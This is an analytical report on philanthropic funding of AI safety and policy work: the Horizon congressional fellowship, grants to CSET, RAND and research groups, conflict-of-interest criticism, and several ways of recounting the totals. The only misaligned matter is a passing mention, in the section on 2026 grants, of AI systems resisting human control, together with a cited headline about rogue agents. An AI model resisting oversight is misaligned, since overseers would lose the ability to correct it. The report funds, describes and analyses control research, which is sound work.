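Open Philanthropy started the fellowship under its own name, with Horizon's founders working as consultants. The $2.87 million covered grants to individual fellows and some of their hosts, as well as the cost of running the programme. Of the 15 fellows in the first group, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. The average cost was about $191,000 per fellow, so the two congressional placements would account for roughly $380,000 if all placements cost the same.

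Horizon then took over the programme. Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* summarises its tax returns:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $20.0 million |

Over the three years, Horizon took in $29.4 million and spent $9.7 million, so an estimate based on grants to Horizon would be about three times as large as one based on its spending. Horizon reported no lobbying for 2022.

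The largest gift was $11,837,990 from Good Ventures. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* dates it to 2023, but Horizon almost certainly had the money by the end of 2022. Its revenue that year was $11,937,990, which equals the gift plus the $100,000 that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave it in 2022. The later date probably reflects Good Ventures' accounting year, which ended in June 2023.

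Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not tell Bordelon how much the funder had spent on Horizon fellows since the first $3 million, because the number was "in flux" and depended on how many fellows stayed for another year. That may have been true of spending, but Open Philanthropy's entities had by then given Horizon four times the published figure, and Horizon had signed the tax return showing its revenue a month before the article appeared. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy, which had provided all of Horizon's funding in 2022.

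The share in later years is harder to establish. Good Ventures and the Action Fund supplied about 41 percent of Horizon's revenue from 2022 through 2024. Grantable also lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. All three manage donor-advised funds, so the original donors may be anyone, including Open Philanthropy. Grantable's entries add up to $30.1 million, more than Horizon's total revenue for the period, so at least one entry must have the wrong date or amount.

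Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation by an organisation that advises donors, says that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can cite this retention as proof that Horizon brings lasting expertise into government, and critics can cite it as proof that Horizon's influence continues after it stops paying fellows.

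The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published after August 2025, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Grantable's 2026 profile of Horizon lists current pay of $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows, plus up to $21,000 in health, training and relocation support. At the higher rate, supporting all 15 congressional fellows for a year would cost about $2 million, before the cost of training them and running Horizon, so placing staff in Congress is cheap compared with running a think tank.

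### Do the fellows have a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group POGO, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on matters that could benefit their backers. An Open Philanthropy web page had listed drafting legislation among the fellows' likely tasks. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that routing the money through Horizon seemed to hide where it came from. He compared this to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for congressional foreign policy staff through a foundation that only appeared independent.

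Stretton described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", which treats Open Philanthropy as part of that industry. Open Philanthropy did have ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz replied that any return on his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy, and Levine said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares.

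If Moskovitz keeps that promise, he has little to gain financially from the fellows' work. Open Philanthropy still has a policy interest, because it wants the government to take catastrophic risks seriously. Stretton's objection based on that interest would apply even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had ever invested in an AI company, and it would also apply to many other privately funded fellowships.

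Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it. Several congressional offices said their own staff supervised the fellows and set their work.

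The programme's early documents complicate this defence. The original announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Its stated aim was to "grow the community" of people working where US policy met Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to the distant future. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's fellowship page no longer had this language when Bordelon wrote about it.

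These documents are good evidence that Open Philanthropy hoped to build a community around its priorities. They do not show that anyone rejected applicants for their beliefs, or that Horizon told fellows what to do during their placements. Advertising on the EA Forum could have attracted sympathetic applicants without any screening. But a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims about AI.

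The Examiner looked for effects on policy and found two fellows whose profiles mentioned work on export controls for advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for those chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. National security hawks support such controls for their own reasons, so Banks might well have introduced it without the fellow's involvement.

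### Company money and registered lobbying

The economist Robin Hanson was quoted in a Politico article on December 30, 2023, as saying that the money behind AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of effective altruists. He said that people in technology who disagreed with them lacked the funding or organisations to respond. But Politico had reported on December 3 that technology companies were also funding congressional AI fellows, and it noted in the December 30 article that Rounds's office had two AI staff members funded by Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies.

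Hanson could still be right about fellows who worked on catastrophic risk. Testing his remark would require knowing how much each side spent on fellows and what those fellows worked on. Not all companies that pay for fellows oppose safety rules, so their spending can't simply be counted as opposition.

Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other programmes, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional technology fellows, which is fair evidence that the practice is ordinary. However, these programmes are not entirely separate from Horizon, which has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

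Large technology companies spent far more on registered lobbying than AI safety groups did. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, repeated Politico's account of the fellows and reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That sum covers every issue the companies lobbied on, from taxes to antitrust, so only part of it concerned AI. Politico reported on registered lobbying by AI safety groups in February 2024. The Future of Life Institute spent $180,000 in 2023, about a quarter of 1 percent of the five companies' total for the previous year.

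### Later grants and campaigns

RAND's funding continued to grow after Politico's articles. Grantable lists nine grants from Good Ventures for 2023 and 2024 totalling $39.3 million, more than twice the $15.5 million Bordelon reported. Not all of the $39.3 million was for work on AI. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025, which Matheny divided among technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and a research fund. An estimate based on the funder's category would count the China centre as AI safety spending.

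By 2026 reporters were paying more attention to Anthropic and its allies. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported for the Washington Examiner that the company's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI's harms. Anthropic itself announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action, half of the $40 million that Gage later reported. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That budget exceeded Horizon's total spending from 2022 through 2024.

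## What the funders disclose, and a recount under different definitions

Critics and reporters built their totals mainly from the donors' own published lists. Open Philanthropy usually published a web page for each grant, giving the recipient, amount, date and purpose. This openness counts in the funders' favour. The funders say that most of the money pays for research and training, that their policy work is nonpartisan, and that the people they fund reach their own conclusions.

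### The funders' case

Open Philanthropy described its policy giving well before the controversy began, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020. The article lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made at least partly to improve AI governance, with a rough guess at how much of each grant supported that purpose. The guess was over 90 percent for 22 grants, including CSET's launch grant. It was between 35 and 90 percent for four, including OpenAI's, and under 35 percent for the other 11. The article gives no dollar total, and the percentages played no official role in budgeting.

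"Governance" is also a broader term than policy advocacy, because it covers companies' own rules as well as laws. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no fixed list of policies it wanted. It paid for research and training partly because it was unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards.

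By late 2024 its AI policy staff had firmer views. They thought the leading AI companies needed substantial regulation, but said they spent almost no time advocating particular policies themselves. Instead they funded many groups to develop, debate and promote ideas. Some of these groups took nearly opposite positions, and some doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. According to the staff, most of the AI money went to developing talent and to basic research, and almost all the American work was nonpartisan or bipartisan.

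The claim to be nonpartisan needs qualification. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, so Coefficient Giving's staff look for other donors to support them. The full set of groups the staff help is therefore probably more politically balanced than the set Good Ventures funds.

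Some donors align themselves more closely with particular policies than others do. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an online grantmaking platform's digest of donors, lists liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches among Jaan Tallinn's priorities.

### Annual totals for AI safety

Coefficient Giving's published totals cover AI safety in a broad sense. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organization's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". She expected the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. Biosecurity is counted separately.

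Manifund's estimate for 2025 is higher. Manifund first put Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million, based on 226 entries in the public lists of two funds. By November 1, 2026, it had raised this to $409 million, based on 232 entries. Of that, $324.3 million comes from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The rest, about a fifth, comes from a fund with a wider purpose than AI, which Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes as covering work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. That work includes strengthening the effective altruism movement.

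| What the 2025 figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $157 million |
| Public grants from the AI fund | $324 million |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $351 million |
| Public grants from the AI fund and the general catastrophic-risk fund | $409 million |
| All causes | over $1 billion |

The $157 million comes from Coefficient Giving's annual letter, which gives $46 million for 2024. If the $351 million includes all of the funder's AI grants, at most the remaining $194 million could have gone to policy. The real amount would be much lower, since that remainder also had to cover training, careers and computer security. But Oehlsen's wording doesn't mention policy, and if her total excludes policy grants, it sets no upper limit on them.

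The forecast of $1 billion for 2026 first appeared in May, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus more from dozens of other donors his organisation was advising. This was a sharp change from the annual letter in March, which said AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Coefficient Giving then committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

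Much of the new money is for technical work. The largest grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will research how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they resist, will get more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. These three grants make up about a quarter of the expected total for 2026, and some of the money will be spent in later years.

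AI has also become a larger part of Coefficient Giving's work. In 2024 its staff could say that AI was a minority of what they did. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That half, the AI commitments and the $150 million already committed to biosecurity total more than $2 billion, so the TNW figure is either rounded or measures payments rather than commitments.

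The 2025 figures for all the donors in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $566 million, 72 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. The expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund warns that many of these figures are guesses and that some money appears under more than one donor. Even so, a critic can now accurately say that donors expect to put more than $1 billion into AI safety in a single year. Weiss-Blatt reached that amount only by adding Buterin's gift to about a decade of grants. It would still be wrong to call the money advocacy spending, because so much of it pays for technical research.

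### The missing total for policy

Nobody appears to have published a total for AI policy advocacy alone. The closest is Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, it initially covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders, and users can break the money down by cause. By November it covered $3.5 billion. Manifund cautions that AI assigned most of the cause labels, some of which may be wrong, and that its totals for donors who don't report their grants are guesses. Someone could use Trace to roughly estimate the policy total, but would need to check the largest entries by hand.

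Searching Open Philanthropy's own records for the word "advocacy" would find only about $3.6 million in funding. Open Philanthropy described Americans for Responsible Innovation, which received $3 million over two years, as an advocacy organisation. It also filed a $580,236 grant to Good Ancestors Policy for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy" under AI risk.

Such a search would miss a much larger grant to a group that works only on AI policy. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records $11,510,081 over two years for the think tank of that name, which works on AI standards, international governance and the governance of computing power. The grant is for general support, so the institute can spend it on any of its activities, and the entry doesn't divide it between research, training and meetings with officials. An estimator could count all of it because the institute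 works only on policy, or none of it because a think tank mainly produces research.

### What the public record leaves out

Coefficient Giving's public lists are incomplete, especially for recent grants. At the start of November 2026, the two funds listed $287 million for the year so far, less than Oehlsen said the organisation had committed in August alone. The Resolution grant, the new Redwood grant and the money for Tsimerman's institute were missing. The 2025 listings also seem incomplete. The annual letter mentions more than 200 technical safety grants that year, but the AI fund's list has only 189 grants of all kinds.

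Some of these grants may appear later, and entries also change after publication. The general catastrophic-risk fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, which Manifund attributes to changes to grants' dates or categories. Other donors' lists also have gaps. The Future of Life Institute's page for 2025 lists eight grants totalling $7.1 million, while its accounts show $26.7 million in grants to other organisations.

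The record is weakest on money that other donors give on Coefficient Giving's advice. It advises over 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety, and they mostly make their own gifts instead of paying into a shared fund. Coefficient Giving says the source of money matters more in policy than in other fields. A conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, as does a group working on European policy from European ones. Many grantees also want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their budget.

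The missing gifts are therefore probably more concentrated in policy than the published grants are, so a count based on the public lists likely understates policy advocacy by more than it understates research. But treating all the advised money as Coefficient Giving's own would be an exaggeration, because the donors it advises on catastrophic risks make their own decisions and, at least in 2024, turned down most of its recommendations.

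These grant lists exclude personal political donations. Trace draws on tax returns and donors' websites but not election filings. An estimate could include contributions from those filings, but a donor may support a candidate for many reasons besides AI.

Moskovitz also makes grants through other channels. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A count limited to Coefficient Giving's lists would miss this money, and a count that credited the whole fund to Tallinn would wrongly attribute Moskovitz's share to him.

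Regranting can cause the opposite problem, with the same dollars counted twice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety. BlueDot has since made more than $9 million in grants. CSET also passes money on. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and CSET among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a technical research group. A total that includes both the grants to CSET and all of FAR.AI's income may count some of Good Ventures' money twice.

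Investments are harder still to classify. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy work might affect. This deals with one of the conflicts that Politico's critics raised, but money invested in an AI company could then be recorded as a gift to a malaria charity. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

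### A recount of Politico's grants

Counting the same grants under different definitions shows how much the definition alone can change the total. The table takes grants that Politico named in 2023 and adds them in four stages. In the final column, the amounts for the first group of fellows, CSET's later 2021 grant and RAND's biosecurity work come from the funder's records, and the rest come from Politico.

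| Definition | Grants added, as Politico reported them | Total from Politico's amounts | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship only | First group of fellows, nearly $3 million | nearly $3 million | $2.9 million |
| Add AI think-tank grants | CSET, $55 million and $42 million; RAND, $5.5 million | about $105 million | $102.3 million |
| Add AI research groups | OpenAI, $30 million; Center for AI Safety, $5.2 million; Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $5.5 million and $11 million | about $157 million | $154.0 million |
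| Add biosecurity | RAND, $10 million | about $167 million | $168.0 million |

These grants are only an illustration. They leave out Horizon's later funding, two grants to CSET and RAND that Politico did not mention, and everything since 2023. Within the set, the corrections change each total by at most about $3 million, while the broadest definition gives a total 58 times as large as the narrowest.

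Even the narrowest total includes money for people outside government. At the average cost per fellow, the five fellows in Congress and federal agencies account for a little under $1 million, and most of the rest went to fellows at think tanks and other nonprofits. Counting the whole fellowship but leaving out think tanks is therefore inconsistent.

### Which of these grants paid for advocacy?

Critics count the fellowship because people who draft laws and brief legislators can shape policy from inside the government. The funders can reply that the host offices supervised the fellows, which is a good reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy controlled their work. But Open Philanthropy had paid to place people who might share its concerns in policy jobs. If advocacy means work meant to change what governments do, the government placements fit reasonably well, even though Open Philanthropy could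 not be sure what change would result.

Some of the critics' best evidence on think tanks comes from Open Philanthropy's 2020 article, which indicates that the funder hopes think-tank research will change policy. The article opens with a 1991 report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, which Ash Carter and others wrote with money from the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the senators' bill, which provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Open Philanthropy wrote that stories like this helped inspire its own giving, and it listed "practice and influence" as an aim alongside research.

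The funders reply that grantees choose their own conclusions. CSET and RAND both told Politico the same, and the disagreements among grantees support them. This is a strong answer to the charge that the donor was buying support for a particular bill. It answers the broader charge less convincingly, because a donor can influence a debate by deciding which subjects get full-time researchers, even if those researchers disagree.

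The reply is also weaker for some newer grants. Muehlhauser says his team increasingly identifies a gap in the field, looks for a founder and helps that person start an organisation to fill it. Such a group may reach its own findings, but its funder has already chosen what it will work on. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns in the 2026 annual letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

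The research groups are harder to count as advocates. Open Philanthropy guessed that 35 to 90 percent of its OpenAI grant supported governance, or $10.5 million to $27 million. But its definition of governance included how companies manage their own technology, so OpenAI did not necessarily spend that money trying to influence governments. The Berkeley centre mainly does technical research. The Center for AI Safety is closer to advocacy, since it has issued a public statement on extinction and has a lobbying affiliate, so it would be reasonable to count part of its $5.2 million.

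Critics can still argue that technical research shapes policy indirectly. Coefficient Giving takes credit for funding tests of dangerous AI abilities that national AI safety institutes have adopted. But by that standard, most science that governments use is advocacy, including research on vaccines and air pollution. A count that includes technical research measures the donors' possible influence on policy, which covers much more than their spending on advocacy.

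RAND's biosecurity grant does not belong in a total for AI policy advocacy, because most biosecurity work is not about AI. The two subjects overlap where AI might help someone create a dangerous pathogen, but Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity giving separately. The grant does belong in an account of these donors' influence in Washington, which was Politico's subject.
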